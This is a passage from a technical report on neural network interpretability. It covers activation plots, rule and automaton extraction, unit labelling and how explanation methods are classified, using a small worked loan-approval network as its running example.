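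### Plotting many inputs at once

The loan network has two hidden activations, so we can plot its eight applicants without losing any information about the hidden layer:

| Position (h₁, h₂) | Applicants at this point | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (0,1,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,1) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (1,0,0) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1,1,1) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (1,1,0) | 3 |

Five applicants land on the same point. The hidden layer has discarded every difference between them, so later layers can't treat them differently. A straight line, 2h₁ + h₂ = 1.5, separates the approved applicants from the refused ones. But distances in the plot don't correspond to differences in score. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0) are equally far from (0, 0), yet the applicant at (0, 1) scores 1 and is refused, while the applicant at (1, 0) scores 2 and gets the loan.

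Larger networks represent each input with hundreds or thousands of activations. A two-dimensional plot requires reducing these to two numbers per input. The two best-known methods for this are t-SNE, from 2008, and UMAP, from 2018.

t-SNE first turns the distances between activation lists into probabilities of being neighbours. For an input i, the probability of choosing j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

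where the sum leaves out i itself. The program sets σᵢ separately for each input so that every input has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting known as perplexity. It then averages the two directions to give each pair one probability pᵢⱼ. For points yᵢ and yⱼ on the page, it calculates a similar probability qᵢⱼ, which is proportional to 1/(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). Finally, it moves the points to make this sum as small as possible:

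Σ pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Because of this sum, t-SNE gives much more weight to close neighbours than to distant points. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01 in the plot adds 0.23 to the sum, while a pair with p = 0.001 and the same q contributes only about −0.002. Separating true neighbours therefore increases the sum substantially, but the distance between two unrelated groups has little direct effect on it.

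UMAP connects each input to a fixed number of nearest neighbours. It then pulls connected points together on the page and pushes other points apart. The strength of a connection from input i to a neighbour at distance d is

w = exp(−(d − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always gets the full strength of 1, whether it is very close or very far away.

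Short distances are the most trustworthy in both kinds of plot. Points that sit close together are often neighbours in the network too, although two dimensions can't preserve every neighbourhood, and some settings can make random data look clustered. The gap between two groups is a poor measure of how different they are. Both methods also adjust their scale to the local density, so little can be inferred from a group's size about how varied its members are.

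Görgün and colleagues used t-SNE to compare pictures from their method, VITAL, with photos of five dog breeds. The photos formed five separate groups. VITAL's pictures fell in the middle of the right groups, while pictures from the 2017 method gathered at a single point outside all of them. The plot is reasonable evidence of which images are neighbours, but not of how far the 2017 pictures are from the photos, which has to be measured on the original activations. Pictures from another method, DeepInversion, also fell in the right groups, even though people could hardly recognise a dog in them.

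Principal component analysis (PCA) is a useful check. It projects the activations onto the directions in which they are most spread out. Projection can bring points closer together but never move them further apart, so a large gap in a PCA plot is real, as long as the software hasn't rescaled the axes. Points that look close may still be far apart in a direction that the plot doesn't show.

### Software

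The Lucid library implements the 2017 method, but it supports only TensorFlow 1, so it is no longer practical for new work. Lucent adapts it for PyTorch. Xplique, which Fel and colleagues used for their comparisons, builds on Lucid and also includes attribution methods. Fel and colleagues' website, Lens, lets visitors browse pictures of what a ResNet-50 learned for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The TensorBoard projector plots activations with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. Users can select a point to see its nearest neighbours in the original space and check whether points that look close really are. The projector is the safest of these tools to rely on because TensorBoard was still receiving releases in 2025. Captum Insights displays attributions from Captum over images and text in a browser. Lucent, Xplique and Captum Insights have smaller user bases, and anyone planning to depend on them should first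 check for a recent release that works with their version of PyTorch or TensorFlow.

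## Mining a network's behaviour for rules and patterns

A reader can see in a plot of the loan network's hidden layer that one straight line separates the approved applicants from the refused ones. When there are thousands of units and millions of inputs, a program has to search for such patterns. In mining, the program runs the network on many inputs, records its behaviour and searches the records for regularities. The last step is to check the findings on inputs not used in the search.

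The loan network's records fill only eight rows, and a search soon finds the rule "approve if the applicant has an income and savings". It gives the same decision as the network in all eight cases, so its fidelity is 100%. In general,

fidelity = 1 − (inputs on which the rules and the network disagree) / (all inputs tested)

True outcomes don't enter the formula. If the network wrongly refuses good borrowers, the rules have to refuse them too to score well.

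The choice of inputs can greatly change the mined rule. Suppose the lender's records include nobody with savings but no income. Six of the eight kinds of applicant remain, and the shorter rule "approve if the applicant has savings" fits all six. On the full table it wrongly approves (0,1,0) and (0,1,1), so its fidelity is 75%. Checking the rule on more of the lender's records wouldn't expose the mistake if they had the same gap.

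### Three strategies from 1995

Most early mining research looked for if-then rules. According to Zilke's *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted the methods in 1995 by how much of the network they use. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods form rules for individual units and then combine them. Eclectic methods mix the two.

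Decompositional rule extraction is usually a kind of mining, because it examines the network's units but produces rules that only approximate the network's decisions. The name now causes confusion because "decomposition" has a different modern sense.

One of the oldest decompositional methods, Fu's KT algorithm of 1994, searches for combinations of inputs that push a unit's sum above its threshold. In the loan network's first unit, income or savings alone gives a sum of 0, and both together give 1, so the unit needs both. KT derives this rule from the weights, so gaps in the lender's records don't affect it. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

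A pedagogical method called BIO-RE has the same difficulty. It runs the network on every possible combination of yes-or-no inputs and derives rules from the outputs. For the loan network, that means filling in the eight-row table. With 30 such inputs, the table would have more than a billion rows.

### Learning a tree by asking questions

TREPAN, a pedagogical method that Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, does not query the network on every possible input. It builds a decision tree, a series of questions about the input that ends in a decision, from examples that the network labels.

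The program starts with the training inputs and the network's decisions on them. It then repeatedly expands the most promising endpoint n of the tree, the one with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at n. An endpoint gets priority if many inputs arrive there and the tree often disagrees with the network about them. If too few training inputs arrive at an endpoint, TREPAN invents more that fit the answers so far and asks the network about those as well. It then picks the question that best separates the network's decisions, and continues until the endpoints are nearly uniform or the tree reaches a size limit.

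TREPAN can also test whether at least M of N conditions hold. The single test "at least 2 of {income, savings}" reproduces every decision of the loan network, whereas an ordinary tree would need two tests.

The invented inputs help with the gap in the lender's records. An ordinary tree learner would split on savings, which separates the six kinds of applicant perfectly, and stop there. TREPAN could invent more applicants with savings before deciding. Two of the six recorded kinds have no income, so if the program gave the new applicants incomes at the same rate, about a third would have none. The network would refuse them, and the tree would need a question about income. But some invented inputs may describe people who couldn't exist, and the tree may grow larger to match the network on them.

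### Extracting rules layer by layer

Zilke's own method, DeepRED, extends an earlier decompositional method to networks with several hidden layers. It runs the training inputs through the network, records all the activations, and uses the program C4.5 to learn a decision tree that predicts the network's decision from the last hidden layer. For the loan network, the result is "approve if h₁ > 0.5". DeepRED then takes each condition in that rule and learns another tree that predicts it from the layer below. In this network that layer is the input, and the tree gives "h₁ > 0.5 if income and savings". Substituting this rule into the first gives "approve if income and savings". DeepRED doesn't learn a tree for the second hidden unit, because that unit doesn't appear in the first tree.

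DeepRED can still produce wrong rules when the data has gaps, because it learns what a unit does from examples, while KT works from the unit's weights. If the training data for C4.5 includes no applicant with savings and no income, C4.5 learns "h₁ > 0.5 if savings", and the final rule has the same mistake as before.

The hidden layers can still make a large difference. Zilke built a network by hand that detects whether an odd number of its eight inputs equal 1. Trees that saw only inputs and outputs never did better than chance on new inputs, because knowing seven of the inputs still tells you nothing about the answer. The network compares its inputs in pairs, though, so DeepRED only had to see the four combinations of each pair somewhere in the data. With 150 of the 256 possible inputs, it extracted rules that matched the network perfectly. The results on other networks were mixed:

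| Network's task | DeepRED | C4.5 on inputs and outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Odd number of ones among eight inputs | 1,024 conditions, 100% fidelity | No better than chance |
| Artificial data involving comparisons between inputs | 12 conditions, about 93% | 265 conditions, about 92% |
| Recognising handwritten zeros | 120,426 conditions, 94% | 8 conditions, about 94% |

C4.5 alone also did much better on a second artificial dataset, whose underlying rules were easy to write as a tree.

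DeepRED also needed a lot of memory and time. Of 141 runs, 65 failed, 54 because they needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory and 11 because they took longer than 24 hours. In one run on handwritten zeros, DeepRED extracted 275,104 rules, but the program ran out of time before it could calculate their fidelity.

All the memory failures happened while DeepRED was merging rules from different layers. If a rule has three conditions, and ten alternative rules from the layer below describe each condition, substituting them produces 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules. The number can multiply again at the next layer.

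*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) avoids this multiplication with a method called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer separately, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's decision from that layer's activations. It then labels every training input by whether its activations there meet all of a given rule's conditions, and learns new rules that predict this label directly from the original inputs. If ten rules are enough to describe the three conditions jointly, ECLAIRE adds ten rules instead of 1,000. It combines the rules from all layers and decides new cases by majority vote among them.

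With the tree learner C5.0, ECLAIRE's running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training inputs and m the size of the largest layer. Doubling the training data can therefore multiply the time by eight, but this is still much slower growth than DeepRED's, which is exponential. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran their experiments on a 2016 laptop, with a limit of six hours each. They report that ECLAIRE produced more accurate and shorter rule sets than DeepRED and used orders of magnitude less time and memory.

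*A redescription mining framework for post-hoc explaining and relating deep learning models* (Mihelčić, Grubišić and Keber, 2025) compared the methods on two medical datasets and found a less clear advantage in fidelity. On breast cancer data, fidelity was 89.6% for ECLAIRE, 89.8% for a DeepRED variant and 89.6% for a tree learned from inputs and outputs alone. On dementia data with five possible diagnoses, the figures were 55.9%, 44.8% and 44.0%. These differences were not statistically significant, and fidelity was too low for any of the methods to explain the network well.

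### Automata from recurrent networks

Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. They can respond to the order of events, which an ordinary list of if-then rules describes poorly. A finite automaton describes it better, using a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and item.

The loan network has no memory, so imagine a second small network that reads a borrower's monthly payments. Its hidden state starts at h = 0 and follows

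h ← ReLU(h + m)

where m is 1 for a missed payment and 0 otherwise. The network flags the borrower once h reaches 2. In the 1990s Omlin and Giles extracted automata by dividing the range of each hidden unit into intervals and treating each occupied cell as a state. Cutting h at 0.5 and 1.5 gives three states: no missed payments, one missed payment, and flagged. Each missed payment moves the borrower one state further until the flag, and each payment made leaves the state unchanged. This automaton always agrees with the network, even though h can grow without limit.

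A coarser division with a single cut at 1.5 fails because it puts borrowers with no missed payments and borrowers with one in the same state, even though another missed payment would flag only the second group. A finer division can produce too many cells, because their number grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

In 2018, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav avoided choosing the cells in advance by using L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton through queries. It first checks whether the network accepts particular sequences. Two beginnings of a sequence need separate states if adding the same continuation to both produces different answers. In the payment example, one more missed payment distinguishes a borrower who has missed one from a borrower who has missed none. The algorithm then proposes an automaton and compares it with a rough division of the network's hidden states. If the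 two give different results for a sequence, the algorithm runs the network on it to determine whether to correct the automaton or refine the division.

This search can also find the network's own errors. Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simplified email addresses. It made no mistakes on its training or test data, but the extraction process found short strings that it classified wrongly. A finite automaton can't match every network. For example, no finite automaton can check whether brackets balance at unlimited depth, so one extracted from a network that counts brackets is right only up to some depth.

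### Labelling single units

Mining can also produce names for units. Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels showing about 1,200 concepts, such as dogs, wheels and the colour red. For each unit of an image network, the program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds only 0.5% of the time. It marks the areas A where the activation is above that level and compares them with the areas C that show a concept:

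overlap = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

If a unit's marked areas cover 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 1,500, and they share 500, together they cover 2,000 pixels and their overlap is 500/2,000 = 0.25. The unit gets the label of the concept with the highest overlap, provided that overlap is above 0.04.

That threshold is lenient, because if the two areas are the same size, a unit can get its label even when less than 8% of each area overlaps the other. The labels also describe only a unit's strongest responses, and the program can't assign a label for a concept that nobody marked. The method is still useful for comparing networks, since it applies the same test to every unit. Bau and colleagues found far fewer concept detectors after they mixed a layer's units together at random, which is early evidence for treating neurons as meaningful parts.

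In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the fixed list of concepts with free text when they described GPT-2's 307,000 neurons. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation marked on each token, and wrote a short description. In a separate step, GPT-4 used only this description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The score measured how well the estimates followed the real activations, and most scores were low.

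High scores could be misleading too. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues tested the best-scoring descriptions as claims about when a neuron should be active, and found high error rates. Changing the neurons also had little of the effect on the model's behaviour that the descriptions implied. A neuron described as responding to years, for example, may ignore many years and respond to other numbers. GPT-4 can't rule this out if it sees only the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.

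Researchers have since made labelling cheaper and built systems that test units by experiment. In 2024, a team at EleutherAI asked a model only whether a passage would activate a feature, instead of having it estimate the activation at every token. MAIA, a system from MIT, runs experiments such as editing an image to see whether a unit's response disappears. AI agents also wrote Goodfire's 2026 neuron descriptions.

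### Linking groups of units to facts about the inputs

Descriptions of single units leave out how units work together. Mihelčić and colleagues search for combinations with redescription mining, which looks for two rules in different vocabularies that pick out the same inputs. One rule might concern activations and the other a patient's test results. The Jaccard index measures the match:

J = (inputs that satisfy both rules) / (inputs that satisfy at least one)

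In the loan network, "h₂ > 0.5" and "income and no past default" are both true only for applicants (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), so J = 1. "Income" alone is true for four applicants, including those two, so its J with "h₂ > 0.5" is 0.5.

The program divides each unit's activations into intervals and learns trees that predict the interval from the other data. It turns the trees into rules and keeps pairs of rules that match well and are unlikely to do so by chance. In a network trained to diagnose dementia, one pair linked the activations of three neurons to ranges for five clinical measurements. Twelve patients satisfied both rules and 16 satisfied at least one, so J = 0.75. Of those 16, eight had early cognitive impairment, seven had late impairment, and one had Alzheimer's disease. This suggests that the three neurons together help to detect impairment, but only an experiment that changes their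 activations could confirm this.

The method described significantly more neurons when it compared two trained networks than when it compared two networks with random weights. It passed this check on all three datasets tested, whereas automated labels have failed it. Redescriptions also reproduced the breast cancer network's decisions with a fidelity of 97.7%, against about 90% for ECLAIRE and DeepRED. One likely reason is that redescriptions can use "or" and "not" as well as "and". Relating two layers of 30 neurons each over 5,000 inputs took around half an hour.

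The tool described in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) searches for activation patterns that predict a chosen property of a network's output, which can be a particular decision or that the output is correct. It records one layer's activations, learns a decision tree from them, and keeps as rules only the paths on which every training input has the property. It then tests these rules on new inputs. Rules that predict correctness can serve as a warning system once the network is in use.

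For a small network that reads handwritten digits, Prophecy found that a pattern of 15 units being on or off implied a correct answer of 2. On test images, the rule was right 94.7% of the time when it applied, but it covered only 18.4% of the cases it was meant to find. Rules that must be pure are often very reliable but leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained.

### Rules that hold only where the data lie

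A rule summarises the inputs someone collected and may fail on other inputs. The same is true of labels for units. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in the language model BERT could seem to represent one simple concept in one collection of text and a quite different one in another.

Recording more activations doesn't help if there are too few inputs. Gopinath and colleagues also applied Prophecy to the image-and-text model CLIP, using 263,168 activations for each of 497 images of cars and trucks. With so many activations, a tree can easily find some that separate the training images by chance. One rule for correct answers was right every time on the training images but only 67% of the time on the test images. The published percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 test images correctly and 49 incorrectly, and that the rule accepted 69 of the first group and 34 of the second.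 Gopinath and colleagues think these rules show potential, but this one accepted about 69% of both groups, so it didn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

A rule that covers only the inputs that actually occur may be enough for forecasting, but it can still be a false account of the network. If the lender never gets an applicant with savings and no income, "approve if savings" predicts every decision it will make, even though the rule is false of the network. Forecasts based on the rule will fail when different people start to apply. It is better to look beyond the collected data, by inventing inputs as TREPAN does, reading the weights as KT does, or proving that the rule holds.

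### Rule sets too long to read

People can usually understand one if-then rule, but Belle and Papantonis (2021), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, point out that a very large number of simple rules would stop a person from working out the model's decision by thought alone. DeepRED's 120,426 conditions for handwritten zeros are well past that point. Redescription mining produced 317,284 pairs of rules when it compared two language models, although the program groups them by neuron. One description of the dementia network's Alzheimer's diagnoses used 24 conditions on the units of a single layer. Removing such first-layer rules from the descriptions raised their fidelity from 43.1% to 48.1%.

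The form of the rules is part of the problem. Zilke gives the example of a unit that checks whether one input is at least as large as another. The unit needs only two weights. A tree that compares one input at a time with a fixed number has to approximate the slanted line between the two cases in steps, and may need a separate comparison for every training example.

The loan network has the same problem if its inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. It then approves an applicant exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

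I + S ≥ 1.75

3I + 2S − 2D ≥ 3.5

Rules that compare only one input with a threshold cannot reproduce this boundary exactly. The two weighted conditions do, but the second is nearly as hard to explain to an applicant as the network's weights.

A shorter, less exact rule set can be more useful. In the experiment on handwritten zeros, a single condition on one pixel matched the network 87% of the time, and eight conditions matched it about 94% of the time. Removing unimportant inputs first also helps. Zilke could disconnect 204 of the 784 pixels while lowering the network's accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, and this kind of pruning let DeepRED finish several extractions it otherwise couldn't. Anyone who uses a short rule set should know how often it disagrees with the network and, if possible, on which inputs.

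Another answer is to train a network that doesn't need approximate rules. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, pushes the weights towards whole numbers during training so that each unit computes a formula in Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. In that logic, "x and y" has the value max(0, x + y − 1), which is exactly what the loan network's first unit computes from income and savings. On one small benchmark, the formula read from the trained network classified 97.2% of cases correctly. Because the method works during training rather than post hoc, it can't explain an ordinary network that has already been trained.

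### How hard it is to check a rule

Testing a rule on samples can show that it is false, but not that it holds for every input. Wurm proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) that deciding whether a rule always holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

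The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A solution to one of these puzzles sets each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Wurm builds a ReLU network whose output can reach 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The rule "the output is always below 1" therefore holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking rules would solve all of these puzzles quickly, which nobody knows how to do.

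A further theorem shows that if a finite, consistent set of ordinary if-then rules fixes a ReLU network's exact output for every input, the network's output must be the same for every input. This is because such a rule can restrict the output to a range but can't specify how it changes with the input. Wherever the output does change, there is a small region in which each rule's conditions hold either everywhere or nowhere. Rearranging the outputs slightly within that region would break no rule, so the rules don't fix the exact output there.

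This is a smaller problem than it seems, because most extracted rules describe decisions, not exact scores. The two weighted conditions above determine every approval and refusal the loan network makes, but not its score.

The complexity result also concerns the worst case, and programs called solvers can check many individual rules. Prophecy uses a solver called Marabou. For example, the rule "if h₁ is above zero, the network approves" is right for all eight applicants. But if inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, a solver could find the counterexample (0.6, 0.6, 1), where h₁ is 0.2 and the score is only 0.4. It could also prove the corrected rule "if h₁ is at least 0.75, the network approves", because the first unit then contributes at least 1.5 to the score.

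In Gopinath and colleagues' digit network, Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. The rule limits the values of ten units in the last layer, apparently one for each digit, so it nearly restates how the network chooses the highest score. The rule for the digit 2 uses an earlier layer and would be more informative if proved. After 20 minutes, Marabou had shown that that rule's pattern excludes the digits 4 to 9 but had run out of time on 0, 1 and 3.

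These proofs cover fewer inputs than the rules do, because Prophecy restricts the solver to inputs and activations between the lowest and highest values it recorded for the rule. The loan network's approved applicants all have I = 1 and S = 1, so even the faulty rule about h₁ would pass within those limits. A proof of this kind is still much stronger than a test on samples, because it covers every input in the region, including untested ones. Readers need the limits of that region as well as the rule to know what has been proved.

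### Software

PSyKE, a Python library that began at the University of Bologna, is a good starting point for pedagogical extraction. It includes TREPAN and several other methods, and can write the extracted rules in the logic programming language Prolog. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024), a survey by some of PSyKE's developers, covers 132 extraction methods and notes which have working software.

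The open-source REMIX library contains ECLAIRE and an interface for browsing the extracted rules. DeepRED is harder to use in its original form, since Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues couldn't find an up-to-date version and had to adapt other published code. Prophecy's code is available as DNN-Prophecy, with separate commands for finding rules, proving them, and monitoring a network in use. It can also work from activations the user has recorded elsewhere, which is how its developers applied it to CLIP.

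Network Dissection and OpenAI's 2023 project both have public code for labelling units. EleutherAI's Delphi library is more practical for large language models because it includes scoring methods that need less compute.

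## Where the three kinds of method overlap and where they part

The three kinds of method treat a past default differently even in a network as small as the loan network:

| Kind of method | Result | What happens to the past default | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition (Shapley values from zero) | Contributions of 1.5, 1 and −0.5 for (1,1,1) | It costs this applicant half a point | How does this applicant's score divide among the inputs? |
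| Visualisation (activation maximisation) | The ideal applicant, (1,1,0) | It is absent | Which input gets the highest score? |
| Mining (a rule learned from decisions) | Approve if the applicant has an income and savings | The rule leaves it out | Whom does the network approve? |

All three results are correct and rest on the same facts. A default lowers the score of an applicant with an income and savings from 3 to 2, so its contribution is negative and the ideal applicant has no default. But both scores are above the threshold of 1.5, so the default never changes a decision and isn't needed in the rule.

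Moving the threshold changes the rule but not the contributions or the ideal applicant, because those concern the score and not the decision. At 2.5, the rule becomes "approve if the applicant has an income, savings and no past default". At 0.5, it becomes "approve if the applicant has an income, and either savings or no past default".

An attribution and an ideal input can contain the same numbers but mean different things. Integrated gradients from zero gives the applicant (1, 1, 1) the contributions (1, 1, 0), which are also the ideal applicant's values. The 0 in the attribution means that the default contributed no points, while the 0 in the ideal applicant means that the person has never defaulted.

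A result can mislead when someone uses it to answer a question that a different method answers better. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the network follows the lender's policy against lending to people with a past default. The mined rule is better evidence than the ideal applicant, because it approves people with an income and savings whether or not they have defaulted. The ideal applicant has no default, which might suggest to the auditor that the network follows the policy.

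### Methods that fit more than one kind

LRP decomposes a network's output into relevance scores, which a heatmap then displays. The scores would be the same in a spreadsheet, so LRP belongs with the decomposition methods. Keeping the two steps separate is useful because either can fail on its own. A poor propagation rule gives misleading scores, and a poor colour scale can misrepresent good ones.

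Some attribution methods aren't decompositions, because they score the inputs without dividing the network's output among them. Occlusion's scores for the input (1,1,1) are 2, 2 and −1, which don't add up to the output. The squared slopes in a sensitivity heatmap don't add up to it either.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is harder to place. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain a single output of any model without access to the model's inner workings. LIME first describes the input in parts that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photo. It makes many altered copies by removing parts at random (in a photo, it greys them out) and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear model g to these outputs by minimising

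Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy, and z′ lists which parts of x remain in z. D measures the distance between them. Copies closer to the original get more weight, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficients of g are the explanation, and the user limits g to K parts to keep it short.

For the loan applicant (1,1,1), removing inputs produces only eight different copies, the eight applicants in the original table, so we can use each once instead of sampling. If each removed input halves a copy's weight, the coefficients are 1.67 for income, 1.33 for savings and −0.67 for the default. With K = 2, the explanation would omit the default.

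The coefficients depend on σ. If σ is so large that all eight copies count equally, the coefficients are 1.5, 1 and −0.5, which are also the Shapley values for this network. If σ is very small, they approach the occlusion scores, 2, 2 and −1. Their total therefore ranges from 2 to 3, so LIME's scores need not add up to the output or to the difference between the output and a baseline.

LIME is a mining method, since it collects many outputs and searches them for a regularity, in this case an approximately linear relationship. TREPAN does much the same for a whole network, but with a tree instead of a linear model. LIME is most accurately described as mining that produces an attribution, not as a decomposition. KernelSHAP, one of SHAP's approximation methods, is both mining and decomposition. It also fits a linear model to sampled outputs, but it chooses the weights and constrains the fit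 so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values and add up.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a text classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy on new examples. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would probably do much worse on posts from elsewhere. People use LIME to find problems like this, which test accuracy can miss.

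The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia photos as "retro", no set of patches can explain why, because the colour runs through the whole photo. A linear model also fits badly if the output bends sharply near the input. In the loan network, the fit with halving weights predicts a score of 1.89 for (1,1,1) instead of 2. LIME can measure this kind of error on its own samples and report it.

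Random sampling adds another difficulty for larger inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights the samples, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats sampling as a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. A user can check for this uncertainty by running LIME several times on the same input.

### Why published classifications disagree

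The three kinds of method overlap because decomposition is defined by a property of the parts, visualisation by how the result is used, and mining by how the result is found. One method can easily meet two or all three of these definitions.

Other classifications have similar problems. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) compares eleven papers from 2019 to 2021. Some papers classify methods by how they work, and others by what they produce. A third group describes each method by several largely independent properties, such as whether it explains one decision or the whole model. The rest mix these approaches, often in a diagram that makes overlapping categories look mutually exclusive.

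Reviews classify the same method differently. LIME appears under "surrogate models", "explanation by simplification" and "feature importance", though the first two are names for roughly the same idea. Reviews also differ on DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. One calls DeepLIFT perturbation-based and integrated gradients gradient-based. Another puts integrated gradients with the perturbation methods and DeepLIFT with the methods that exploit a model's structure. Both classifications of integrated gradients are defensible, since the method computes gradients at a series of altered inputs.

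Two well-known surveys of neural network explanation also divide the field into three, but not into the three kinds used here. Ras and colleagues, in *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), distinguish visualisation, distillation and intrinsic methods. Distillation means training a simpler model to imitate the network, and intrinsic methods build the explanation into the network itself. Gilpin and colleagues distinguish explanations of how a network processes data, explanations of how it represents data, and systems that produce their own explanations. Common methods fall into these schemes roughly as follows:

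| Method | Kind used here | Ras and colleagues | Gilpin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP heatmap | Decomposition, then visualisation | Visualisation | Processing |
| Activation maximisation | Visualisation | Visualisation | Representation |
| Attention map | Visualisation | Intrinsic | Explanation-producing |
| LIME | Mining that produces an attribution | Distillation | Processing |
| Rule extraction | Mining | Distillation | Processing |

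Ras and colleagues' visualisation category covers much of what this report calls decomposition, because people usually view attributions as heatmaps. Their distillation category is close to mining, but mining also includes searches that train no substitute model, such as labelling units. Gilpin and colleagues' scheme cuts across all three kinds. Their processing category contains LRP, LIME and rule extraction, which share little except that they explain how a network gets from an input to an output.

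Schwalbe and Finzel's *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes each method by a list of properties, including the task, the model, the form of the explanation and the measures used to evaluate it, rather than assigning it to a single category. Speith similarly proposes separate entries for how a method works, what it produces and how it presents the result, and allows several answers to one entry. In Speith's scheme, LRP exploits the network's structure, produces feature relevance and presents it visually as a heatmap. LIME works by perturbation and produces both a surrogate model and feature relevance.

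A list of properties is better for cataloguing methods because it doesn't require assigning LIME to a single kind. The three kinds are more useful as names for the steps of an analysis, which may have one step or several. A reader can then ask which step an error came from.

### Two networks with the same outputs

Some disagreements between methods have nothing to do with which kind they are. Suppose we add two units to the loan network that always cancel out:

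y = 2·ReLU(I + S − 1) + ReLU(I − 2D) + ReLU(D) − ReLU(D)

The score is the same as before for every input. Shapley values and rules mined from outputs don't change, because both depend only on the outputs. Integrated gradients doesn't change either, because the slopes of the new units cancel along the whole path.

The attribution does change under LRP when only positive contributions count. For (1,1,1), the output unit receives 2 from the original first unit, 1 from one new unit and −1 from the other. The positive contributions total 3, so the original first unit gets two thirds of the score of 2, which is 4/3, and splits it equally between income and savings. The new unit with the positive weight passes the remaining 2/3 to the default. The attribution moves from (1, 1, 0) to (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), and the default now seems to have helped as much as the income did. LRP-0 avoids this because it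 also passes on the −1, which cancels the 1 at the default.

The results of visualisation and mining can change too if these methods use the network's internal activations. The five applicants who shared one point in the original hidden layer now fall on two points, one for those with a past default and one for those without. A search for units that detect past defaults would now find two that do so perfectly.

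In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, argued that two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions. They called this requirement implementation invariance.

The case for this requirement is strongest from an applicant's point of view. If two lenders used these two networks, each applicant would get the same score from both. Yet with positive-only LRP, one lender would tell applicant (1,1,1) that the default played no part, and the other would say that it counted in the applicant's favour. The difference is useless to the applicant, but a dishonest lender could exploit it. For example, if the new units had output weights of 18 and −18, the contributions would be (0.1, 0.1, 1.8), and the default would appear to account for nearly the whole score.

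However, the two networks work differently inside, and someone who wants to understand them needs to know that. If an engineer shrinks the altered network by deleting the new unit with the positive weight, the score of (1,1,1) falls from 2 to 1, and the network refuses the loan. Nobody could have predicted this from the outputs alone. Researchers who trace circuits through a language model are interested in this kind of internal difference.

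Each argument seems right for a different kind of explanation. Input scores are meant to show how the inputs affected the output, so they should be the same for two networks that respond identically to every input. An account of the units should differ between those networks because their units differ. Faithfulness can therefore mean matching a network's outputs or matching its steps, and it helps to specify which.

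Positive-only LRP does badly by either standard here. As an account of the units, it is inaccurate because it includes the unit that adds a point for the default but omits the one that takes the point away.

Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, treat LRP's lack of implementation invariance as a practical problem and address it by converting the network to a standard form before applying LRP, for example by merging a normalisation layer into the layer next to it. A program could similarly merge the loan network's two new units, since they have the same incoming weights, and recover (1, 1, 0). But cancelling units can have different incoming weights. Replacing −ReLU(D) with −½·ReLU(2D) leaves every output unchanged, but the program would need another rule to recognise the pair. Standard forms remove known sources of variation, but they don't guarantee that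 LRP will give all equivalent networks the same explanation.

### Finding a shortcut with all three

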